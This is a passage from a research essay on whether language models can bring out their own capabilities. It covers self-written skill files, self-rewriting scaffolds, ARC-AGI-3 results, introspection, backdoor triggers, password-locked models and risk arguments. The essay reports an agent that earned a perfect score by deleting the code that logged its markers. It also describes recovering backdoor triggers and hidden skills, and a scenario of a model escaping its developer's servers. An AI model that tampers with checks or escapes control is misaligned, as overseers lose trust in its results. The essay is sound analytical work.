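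Lin and colleagues acknowledge that testing a file on the task it came from may overstate the gain. Some of the files contained file names or numerical ranges from the original run. On a task about controlling room temperature, the agent's success rate fell from 80% to 20% when it used its own file, because the file prescribed a calibration method that had suited the first run but was less robust in later ones. On a second benchmark, which had several versions of each task, the agent scored 43% without files, 48% with its own and 72% with human-written ones. The agent ran only once on each of 100 versions, so the difference of five successes between using no files and using its own may be due to chance.

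Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) designed that benchmark, *SkillLearnBench*, to test whether a skill works beyond the example that prompted it. The model writes the skill from one version of a task, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts every version. The researchers selected tasks that an agent usually failed without skills but could solve with human-written ones, which gives human-written skills a built-in advantage.

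They compared several ways of writing a skill. In the simplest, the model wrote it in one pass. In another, the model tried the task with its skill, reviewed the attempt and revised the skill. In a third, it could question a teacher after each failed attempt. The teacher was another model with access to the human-written skill, and it gave hints without revealing that skill. The table shows results for one of the six models that wrote skills, alongside results from the earlier studies.

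| Study | When the model wrote | What it had to go on | Change with its own file | Change with a human-written file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Before an attempt | The task and its environment | −8.1 to −11.5 points | +18.2 to +24.8 points |
| Bek and colleagues | Before an attempt, in the same session | The task | +0.5 | +16.2 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Before an attempt | The instructions and one version of the task | +20.2 | +64.3 |
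| Zhong and colleagues | After an attempt | Its own review | +16.3 | +64.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | After failed attempts | A teacher's hints | +23.8 | +64.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | After a successful run | The record of that run | +6.5 | +12.7 |

### Feedback, checking and context

Experience alone does not seem to be enough. Zhong and colleagues held the tasks and the agent constant and found that skills the model revised after reviewing its own attempt did slightly worse than skills it wrote in one pass. Further rounds of self-review did not help, and the skills drifted away from what the task required. Rounds with the teacher did improve the skills. The teacher stepped in only after a failure and knew what a good procedure looked like, so the model learned that it was wrong and roughly how. Lin and colleagues also had information about success, since they built skills from successful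 runs. An agent facing a new task may have no such feedback. If someone else supplies it, the skill is only partly the agent's own work.

The 20-point gain from skills written in one pass looks surprising given the losses on SkillsBench, especially as 17 of the 20 tasks are adapted from SkillsBench. Part of the explanation may be that the agent scored only 10% without a skill, so a poor skill could not lower its score much.

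An agent that uses more of its skills does not necessarily score higher. In the same results, skills written with a structured procedure similar to the one on SkillsBench had the highest rate of use, at 83%, but raised the score only to 16.7%. The agent used 58% of the skills written in one pass, and those raised the score to 30.3%.

The effect of a fresh session is harder to judge, because none of these studies changed only that. A new agent doesn't see the doubts or evidence behind a file, so it may treat a guess as a fact, as in the case of the millimetres. An agent that continues in the same session still has the reasoning, so the file adds little. A fresh session seems most useful when the file contains something that took a lot of work to find out, such as a procedure that worked after several failures.

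Revision can also adapt a skill file written by someone else to the agent that will use it. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine combinations of model and scaffold on SkillsBench. On 36.78% of the tasks, the same human-written skills helped some combinations and hurt others, partly because agents struggled to carry out the recommended procedures. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 search a large collection of existing skills and refine what it found. This raised its pass rate from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of general computer tasks that has no expert-written skills of its own.

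### Help while the agent is working

People also help agents in the middle of a task. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that people still direct the work. "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

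Those tasks are joint successes of the system and the people, and the figure does not show how many the agent could have finished alone. The kind of intervention also matters, because a person who suggests the next subgoal or points out a mistake supplies part of the eliciting condition, while one who only approves access to a computer gives the agent no information about how to succeed.

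## Scaffolds that the model builds or rewrites

A scaffold is ordinary code, so an agent that can program can rewrite its own scaffold. In the best cases, this has produced much larger gains than self-written skill files have, but people usually supplied an important part of the process.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for realistic AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, relied on tests instead. They started with one simple coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each iteration then had five steps:

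1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The program runs the new agent on 10 benchmark tasks, then on 50 more if it passes, and on another 140 if it is among the best.
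5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. About half of them could.

A new agent joins even if it scores lower than its parent, because a change that doesn't help at once may make a later one possible. The chance that the program picks an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.050, about the same as one that solves 20% and has none (0.047). The ancestors of the best agent included two that scored lower than their own parents. When the program always picked the top scorer instead, the best result was 39.7%, compared with 50% for the full method.

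That 50% was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, where the starting agent had solved 20%. The best open-source agent designed by people solved 51% of the same tasks with the same model. The run of 80 iterations took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Among other changes, the agents replaced the crude editing tool with one that changes a specific piece of text, and added a rule to try again if an attempt had changed only test files.

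Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these changes, while people supplied the starting agent, the rule for picking parents, the benchmark and the budget. The second step, diagnosis, is the hardest to count as the model's own work, because the ideas came from a different model. That model's prompt included the benchmark's hidden tests and the researchers' advice on designing tools. Zhang and colleagues looked for changes tailored to those tests and found none. They also think an agent could do the diagnosis itself.

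In a comparison run, the starting agent wrote all the changes, so improvements to the agents could not make them better at improving themselves. It reached 39%. So 19 of the 30 points came from a search that an unimproved agent could carry out, and at most 11 from self-improvement in the strict sense. (The comparison run also cost less than half as much.)

The best agent's code worked well with some other models. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it raised the score from 14.2% to 28.9%. An agent that the same method had developed on Polyglot reached 30.7%. But the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, and with the two Claude models it gained little more than one point on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent had evolved with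 o3-mini, so it may have made up for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

The agents could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed.

### Programs written for a single task

An agent can also extend its scaffold while it works on a problem. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that starts with a minimal scaffold supplied by people, with only shell commands, and writes further tools as it needs them, without any earlier search. It solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 45.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software problems. These scores don't show how much the added tools helped, because a strong model may do nearly as well with only shell commands. Zhang and colleagues observe that newer models already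 need simpler scaffolds on coding benchmarks.

Recursive language models apply the idea to very long inputs. The scaffold stores the input as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code that searches it, splits it up and calls the model again on the parts. For example, to count how many of 10,000 letters contain a complaint about a late delivery, the model could write a loop that runs a fresh copy of itself on each letter and counts the yes answers.

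According to *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the environment alone lets a model handle inputs longer than it can read at once. Calls to copies of the model help when the answer depends on the meaning of many separate passages. Without them, Qwen3-Coder had to search for keywords instead. People supplied the environment and the function that calls a copy, but the model decides how to divide the work.

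The original experiments allowed only one level of copies by default. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that the method carried over to these models, but that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted output and long delays. The depth limit was therefore a useful part of the scaffold, and it came from people because the models did not limit themselves.

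### More reliable success or new successes

When a new scaffold raises a score, the agent may be solving new tasks or just solving the same ones more often. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by running each task up to 128 times. It used the method from *Meta-Harness* (2026), in which a coding agent proposes new scaffolds for a model whose weights stay fixed. The method's outer loop is simpler than that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. It runs each proposal and stores the code, scores and records, and the coding agent decides which of them to consult. The new scaffold is outside help unless the coding agent runs on the model it is helping. The choice of model for the coding agent matters, since *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) found larger differences between the models that proposed scaffolds than between the coding programs they worked in.

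On LawBench, where a model has to name the criminal charges in a case, the new scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 25 points with a single attempt but by only 3 points with 64 attempts. Over 64 attempts, the model solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once with the old scaffold and 56 with the new one, and 49 tasks were solved with both. GPT-OSS-20B with the new scaffold beat GPT-OSS-120B, a model six times larger, with the old scaffold by 16 points when each had one attempt, but trailed it by 4 points when each had 64.

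A scaffold can make new successes possible when it changes what the model sees. In one question from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, the model needed an article about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old scaffold reused the original question for its second search and never found the article in 128 runs. The new scaffold searched for the name it had just found, retrieved the article in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122.

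Such cases made little difference on the hardest HotpotQA questions. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of them in the old scaffold and 70.7–73.2% in two new ones, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 78% in the old scaffold. The new scaffold for classifying texts also transferred poorly to three datasets not used in the search, where it solved fewer tasks than the old one when both had 64 attempts.

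### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

The clearest recent measure of what a human-written scaffold can add comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. For each level it completes, a system scores

100 × (b/a)², up to a maximum of 115

where a is the number of actions it took and b is a human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline thus earns 25 points. Later levels carry more weight, and the total for a game cannot exceed 100.

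On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On games that are not public, the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed, which carry the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. These two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the table compares results at the same setting.

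| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had argued in July that such gaps reflect a poor test set-up. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and condensed old messages. OpenAI says it trains and deploys its models with these settings. At Astra's launch, OpenAI described the 99.9% score as saturating the benchmark.

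ARC Prize now reports results from both scaffolds. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from all companies under the same minimal conditions, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

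TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more critical. It points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored in the Standard harness. That criticism is fair, but the title overstates the case. Sol had much the same harness features in OpenAI's July test and still scored only 38.3%, so those features alone cannot account for Astra's result.

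The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games. It preserves reasoning that Astra wrote, much as an ordinary chat program feeds a chain of thought back to the model. People supplied this working memory, but Astra wrote the useful content in it. With the adapter among the default settings, Astra's ability to solve these games is therefore self-reached.

Astra scored 36 points lower in the Standard harness at maximum effort, although it could in principle have written down everything it would need. ARC Prize was impressed by its notes, which recorded positions, rules and plans in a compact shorthand that Astra had devised. Either Astra does not identify everything it will need later, or notes cannot hold that information as well as the hidden reasoning does. Oddly, Astra did better in this harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, perhaps because it then puts more of its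 reasoning into the notes.

### When the model writes the scaffold

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether models can build their own scaffolds for these games. They gave each model a general coding program, documentation of the rules and scoring, and code for calling the same model during play. The prompt asked for a system that would score well without wasting money, but did not say how to design it. The model built a first version, which played five development games. The model then received the scores and records of play, and could revise its code twice. The researchers tested every version on twenty other public games that had no influence on the revisions. They ran the whole process 27 times, three for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

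Astra's three final scaffolds scored between 92.6 and 97.6 on the twenty games, and its best first version had already reached 97.1. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the 99.9%, because the games were different and Astra may have seen public ones in training. But they show that a model can write a scaffold that works nearly as well as its developer's. Astra built its systems around Python programs that keep running during a game and reuse successful strategies, rather than copying the Provider Adapter. It designed the scaffolds itself, but somebody still had to ask for one, which counts as human help.

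Other models depended far more on human designers. Claude Opus 5 averaged 40 with its own final scaffolds at the second-highest effort, but it scored 100 on every game with Tycho, a scaffold developed under human direction. The comparison favours Tycho, because its developers had used all the public games to choose among four versions. Tycho also made about 600 calls to the model per game, compared with about 18 in the scaffolds that Opus 5 wrote, perhaps partly because Opus 5 had been prompted to be economical. Spending doesn't fully explain the gap between human-directed and self-written scaffolds, since another human-directed scaffold, Retrodict, scored 99.9 with Sol for about $26 a game, while two of the scaffolds Sol wrote for itself cost more than $30 a game and scored about 44.

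Revising a scaffold was harder than building one. Across the 27 lines, two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the others (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). Nine lines gained more than five points, three lost more than five, and the rest changed by less. Running one unchanged scaffold ten times gave scores from 43 to 55, so small differences are weak evidence of a real change.

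One of the losses may fit OpenAI's explanation of Sol's low scores. Sol's first scaffold in that line linked each request to the previous ones and condensed the history. In a revision, Sol replaced this with independent requests and a short notebook. Over the two revisions, the score fell from 44 to 22 and the cost from $31 to $7 a game. Lehmann and Vahdati do not attribute the lower score to the lost context, because several things changed at once. However, Sol had removed the features that helped it in OpenAI's test. In another line, Sol found that its scaffold was stopping games after 100 decisions, so it raised the limit. It also improved the scaffold's memory of completed levels, and the score rose from 29 to 54.

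Swapping scaffolds between models shows whether each model had more trouble building a scaffold or playing in it. Two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, played no better in scaffolds built by Sol, so poor play limited their scores. Sol scored close to zero in scaffolds built by Claude Sonnet 5, so Sonnet's scaffolds were inadequate regardless of which model was playing.

Evidence from other methods is mixed. Lehmann and Vahdati report that *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found little average gain on new tasks from scaffolds evolved for general computer work, but a substantial gain on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold adapted within each game. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a search for scaffolds that use fewer tokens, offers preliminary evidence that some of its improvements generalise.

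### Whether a score counts as help

One objection is that a model has not elicited anything from itself if people had to supply the score showing which changes worked. A score does not suggest a method, though. In 80 iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the choices of parents and of the final agent could convey at most about 400 bits, much less than the new code contains. But a search by trial and error needs a checker, and here the checker was a set of tests that people had written and hidden from the agent. On the strict definition, the checker is part of the eliciting condition, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not put the whole condition in place.

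The usual reply is that many tasks come with a checker. A compiler rejects faulty code, a software project has its own tests, and a game shows when a level is complete. People made these checkers too, but not to help the model with this task, so they can count as part of the starting input. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program to predict what each move will do and checks it against everything the agent has seen so far. People wrote the checking procedure, but the data comes from the game. In a scaffold that let it run code, Astra wrote the checking procedure as well. For a maze game with moving guards, it wrote a program to compare predictions with observations, along with separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols.

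Astra's first scaffolds make the reply stronger still. Lehmann and Vahdati had tested only whether each one ran and could interact with two games, without requiring any minimum score, so the version that reached 97.1 owed nothing to feedback on performance. Nor did the scores that came later guarantee better decisions. None of the 54 revisions left the previous version in place, though the models were free to do so. Simply keeping whichever version had done best on the development games would have raised the average gain from 2.8 to 4.5 points and cut the number of lines that got worse from 12 to 5. (The researchers chose this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test.)

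Still, the agent must not be able to tamper with the checker. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used a tool when they hadn't. Their scoring program looked for special markers in the agent's records. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem by removing the code that logged the markers. This happened more often when the agents could see the scoring code. A compiler or a game can serve as an independent checker without a human judge, but many tasks have no such checker. A model that writes a legal opinion or a ten-year forecast has little besides its own judgement to check its work, and in Zhong and colleagues' experiments with skill files, repeated self-review did not improve the results.

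## Whether a model knows what would bring out its capabilities

A model that can test its attempts may find a good plan or prompt without knowing why it works. Without a test, it has to recognise in advance what will help. Experiments suggest that models can often write a helpful text without knowing that it would help.

### A safe and its combination

*Ability and Possibility* (Schwarz, 2020) describes a woman, Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. Nothing prevents her from dialling the right number, yet it seems natural to say that she can't open the safe. Schwarz explains this by distinguishing a weaker and a stronger sense of "can". Maisy can open the safe "effectively", because she can do something that amounts to opening it, but she can't open it "transparently", which would mean, roughly, that she could open it just by deciding to.

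Effective ability requires that the agent could form an intention that would cause her to do the thing. Transparent ability also requires her to know that the intention would have that effect. Maisy could form the intention to dial 448-961-5237, and dialing it would open the safe, but she doesn't know that. The red sweets case is the reverse, because the person with the phobia knows how to take a sweet but cannot form the intention to take one.

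Mandelkern and colleagues explained the similar case of Lizzie and the hundred buttons by how much information the speaker takes into account. Schwarz doubts that this is enough. "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" still sounds false on its most natural reading, presumably because the if-clause gives the number to the listener and not to Maisy. In *Ability, control, and chance*, he argues that the stronger sense of "can" also requires epistemic control, which depends on what the agent knows rather than on physical skill.

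Maisy will open the safe every time somebody reads her the number. In the terms used for models, opening the safe is a prompt-dependent capability, and hearing the number is the eliciting condition.

Schwarz also thinks the conditional analysis fails to capture either sense. *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* (2024) compares two people who could each do something that would save some miners, though saving them isn't an option for either person in the stronger sense. The conditional analysis implies that only one of them is able to save the miners, but Schwarz sees no useful sense of "can" that separates the two.

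Such a distinction is useful for language models. A model that habitually writes out its steps will solve problems that a model with other habits gets wrong, even if neither knows what helps. The model that writes out its steps has a self-reached capability, but it elicits that capability by default rather than by foresight, and only foresight requires something like Schwarz's transparent ability.

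Asking a model how a given text would change its behaviour tests whether it can predict the text's effect. A model that faces a hard task has to work in the opposite direction, starting from the behaviour it needs and finding a text that would produce it.

### Describing learned behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in a particular way without describing the behaviour to them, and then asked the models about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained to make risky choices between lotteries and described its predisposition as "risk-seeking". According to the same paper, Plunkett and colleagues took this further by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using a randomly generated weight for each attribute of the options. The models could report the weights accurately without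 observing their own choices, and additional training improved the reports. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments on open-weight models. They trained one model to prefer risky lotteries, another to write insecure code, and a third to play a game in which it had to get its partner to say a particular word without saying it itself. They then asked the models direct questions, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code. They classed 100% of the answers about risk as self-aware, 82% of those about code, and about 70% of those about the game.

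They then tried to get the same answers with a much smaller change, a single steering vector. It did about as well as the full fine-tuning on risk and code and slightly worse on the game. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a similar result for risk as a sign that the self-descriptions come partly from an introspective mechanism. A more modest explanation is that a vector that pushes a model towards risky choices might also push it towards the word "risk" when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety. The vector would then cause both the choice and the description, without any introspection. Plunkett's result is harder to explain this way, since the reports had to match particular numbers.

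Whatever the mechanism is, it seems narrow. The steering vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and applying one vector to questions about the other behavior produced self-aware answers only 10–22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may take on a separate "self-aware" persona in each context. A model that can describe one trained habit may therefore have no general view of what it can do.

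### A new word and the model's own definition of it

Self-descriptions are more useful for elicitation if they work as prompts. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. The researchers trained only the numbers for the new word, until requests that used it produced the intended kind of answer, such as a single sentence. They never told the model what the word meant.

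They then asked the model to describe the word, and put its description into the prompt in place of the word. They scored the result as

(x − base) / (examples − base)

where x is the measured behaviour, "base" is how the model normally behaves, and "examples" is the behaviour in the answers used to train the word. A score of 100% means that the prompt closed the whole gap.

| Behaviour | New word | Model's description | First synonym | Best synonym |
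|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the word itself. The 83% average is slightly inflated because overshooting on wrong answers offsets shortfalls elsewhere. Capping each score at 100% would lower it to 78%. The clear failure was the frequent use of "like", which made up 0.3% of the model's normal text and 9% of the training examples. The model's description raised it only to about 3%.

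The synonyms that the model suggested for the new word worked much less well, and a tester has to try them all to find the best one. Some that worked look wrong to a human reader. In an informal trial, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model. Whether a self-description sounds sensible is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, and Hewitt and colleagues are right to judge the descriptions by their effects.

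This is good evidence that a model can write a prompt that works on itself. But the behaviours are mostly matters of style, and the success of the descriptions shows that a plain request can bring them out. None is a skill the model had been failing to use. The researchers also gave the model the word and asked what it did, which is easier than going from the behaviour to the word.

### Hidden triggers and passwords

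A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Betley and colleagues tested whether models with backdoors could produce their own triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that they could not do so by default. The usual explanation is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that one thing leads to another often fails to infer the cause from the effect. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did produce the trigger after reversal training, which adds examples that run from response to prompt.

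Shen and colleagues tried this on two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the prompt, they explained what a backdoor is, asked the model to inspect itself for one, and gave hints about what triggers are like. For each of 100 requests, they took the best of up to 200 guesses and scored its overlap with the real trigger from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0 without reversal training, and 0.02 and 0.042 with it. Shen and colleagues suspect that small models lack the reasoning ability for this, and note that their backdoors were more complicated than Betley's.

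These results bear on self-elicitation because a trigger is an eliciting condition. The models could write the trigger in ordinary text and responded to it reliably, but they could not work out the trigger from the behaviour. If the reversal curse applies more widely, training on many texts in which a good instruction precedes a good answer would teach a model to follow such instructions but not to come up with them. That may be too pessimistic for ordinary prompts. People write a great deal about when to make a list or check a result, so a model has seen the connection in both directions.

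The models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* use a skill only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They are the clearest example of a prompt-dependent capability, because the researchers know that the models have the skill and that the password teaches them nothing about the task.

The study says that a model "possesses" a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that included a French–English dictionary would not be reasonable for testing translation. The study calls a capability "hidden" from a developer or auditor who doesn't know which prompt works. One could also call a capability hidden from the model itself if the model doesn't know what would bring it out.

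Passwords are an extreme case, however, because a model could not work out an arbitrary password by thinking about a programming problem. There are reasons why a good plan suits its task, so a model that understands the task may be able to work out the plan. The experiments with passwords and triggers show that a model can have a skill and no way to find it, but finding a skill is probably easier in ordinary cases than in these experiments.

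### Labels that fit together

A procedure can also bring out a capability when nobody knows the right prompt. Wen and colleagues tested base models on judging whether a maths solution was correct, whether a factual claim was true, and which of two replies was more helpful. Even with a highly optimised prompt, the models were often no better than chance. Training them on labels they had produced themselves overcame this, and on the helpfulness task it worked better than training on labels from ordinary human raters.

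The labels came from a search for the set with the highest score

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it. If the labels follow a single idea the model has already learned, such as mathematical correctness, each one is easy to predict from the rest, so the set scores better than a muddled one. The model never has to state the idea or know that it is the relevant one.

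The procedure can bring out abilities on tasks where people would struggle to label examples correctly. Human annotators shown two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, correctly picked the man's post 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model trained on its own labels.

Wen and colleagues chose the examples, wrote the rule that two different answers cannot both be true, programmed the search and carried out the fine-tuning. The model supplied only the probabilities used for labelling. The method needs no human labels, but it would count as self-elicitation only if an agent with access to its own weights decided to run it. It also finds whatever distinction is most salient to the model, which is why it failed on the invented preference for poems about the sun.

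### Predicting success before an attempt

An agent deciding how to prepare for a task needs to predict which preparation will work, not just how often it will succeed. Suppose one method solves half the problems in a set and a second method solves only the other half. A model that gives every attempt a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, since its forecasts match how often it succeeds. But it has no basis for choosing a method, so it will solve only half the problems, while a model that could tell which method suited each problem would solve them all.

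In the notation used earlier, a tester who asks "How likely are you to solve this?" wants P(success | x), whereas the agent needs to compare P(success | x, z) across the texts z it might write first. A tester would also have to check that an accurate forecast reflects self-knowledge, because a model could base its forecast only on which problems are hard for everyone. One way is to have a different model forecast the same attempts. If the other model does equally well, the first model's forecasts don't show self-knowledge.

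Agents' choices give weak, indirect evidence that models are poor at predicting what will improve their performance. The models in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment never chose to keep an existing scaffold, although some of their revisions made the scores much worse. The agents that wrote skill files for SkillsBench evidently expected the files to be useful, or at least harmless. Neither experiment had the models make a forecast, though, and they may simply have been doing what the prompt seemed to call for.

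A model's probabilities can be informative after it has written an answer, as Wang and Zhou found with PaLM-2. This helps with choosing among finished attempts, but not with preparing for an attempt.

### Trying things instead of knowing

Maisy could also open the safe by trying every number, since the lock will open when she gets it right. With ten billion combinations at ten seconds each, this could take her more than 3,000 years, but a model works faster and rarely has to search with so little to guide it.

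Shen and colleagues got their models to name their triggers in much this way. After reversal training, they had each model guess its trigger. A program attached each guess to ten requests that the model should refuse and checked how often it complied. Reinforcement learning then rewarded successful guesses, with an extra reward for short ones. The models failed to name the trigger at first, but could name it within a few training steps. Across five kinds of backdoor, Shen and colleagues report an average improvement of 80% over the baselines.

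By the end, a model could name its trigger without further trials, so trial and error had produced something that at least resembles self-knowledge, though it may only be a record of which guess worked. One could test this by having a second model, without the backdoor, make the guesses, which would then be tried on the first. If the second model found the trigger just as quickly, introspection would have contributed little to the search. The researchers also helped a good deal, since they told the model to look for a trigger and already knew what kind of behaviour it would set off.

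Training a password-locked model on its own best-scored attempts can also unlock it without the password. In one version of the experiment, the locked model wrote solutions to 640 problems, a program scored them, and the researchers trained the model on the best 64. Repeating this 50 times recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and at explaining mistakes in code. It worked much less well for maths when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at maths, because too few of the early attempts were correct for the model to learn from.

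Real cases could be harder, according to the study. The weak models in the study had learned from the strong model's answers, so even their poor attempts contained some hint of the hidden skill. A model that has never come close to the right approach might produce nothing for a checker to reward.

Making 32,000 attempts is practical when each is a short program that a computer can mark. If each attempt took an agent eight hours, making them one after another would take 29 years. Some tasks, such as making an irreversible change to a live database, allow only one attempt. Others provide no score. Agreement among a model's own answers can sometimes substitute for a score, but it cannot give the model a standard it does not already have. In all these cases, the model has no practical way to search for the approach that suits it, but someone who knows that approach can make the search unnecessary,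 even if they could not do the task themselves.

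## Whether a capability that needs a human prompt is less dangerous

Someone who knows the right approach to a task can give it to a model that would never have found it. If the task is to break into a computer network, the danger depends partly on who that person is and whether anybody can stop them. A model acting without its developer's knowledge seems less of a threat if it needs such a person's help.

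### The argument from the missing helper

The case for treating prompt-dependent and self-reached capabilities differently runs as follows:

1. A model that acts against its developer's wishes has no helper who knows the right prompt.
2. Without a helper, it can exercise only its self-reached capabilities.
3. A harmful capability that is prompt-dependent is therefore dangerous mainly through misuse, when a person who wants to do harm supplies the prompt.
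4. Developers can limit misuse by restricting access to the model.
5. So a harmful capability is less dangerous if it is prompt-dependent than if it is self-reached.

Suppose a model can plan a break-in only if the prompt describes how an expert would look for weaknesses. A model trying to escape its developer's servers would not have that description. A criminal might have it but would need access to the model, and the developer could screen the criminal's requests or close the account. In the notation used earlier, the danger from a model acting alone depends on P(success | x), while the danger from misuse depends on the highest P(success | x, h) that a malicious user can achieve.

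Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) object in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, cannot separate what a system does only under contrived provocation from what it would do reliably in the situations that matter. The argument needs a distinction like this, but they do not conclude that behaviour seen only under contrived provocation is safe. AI companies rely on the argument's claim about access when they use classifiers to screen requests to their models and the models' answers.

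That claim is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that monitoring, classifiers and limits on users all depend on controlling access to the model, so they don't carry over reliably to open-weight models. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and it has since measured a smaller gap. AISI cautions that open models may not match the larger jumps that closed models made afterwards. Still, a developer that restricts a prompt-dependent capability may delay wider access to it by only months.

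### How well novices draw out help

The argument also assumes that malicious people can supply the prompt. If most of them cannot, prompt-dependent capabilities are even less dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on whether they can, a randomised trial.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but nobody received a protocol or any guidance in the laboratory.

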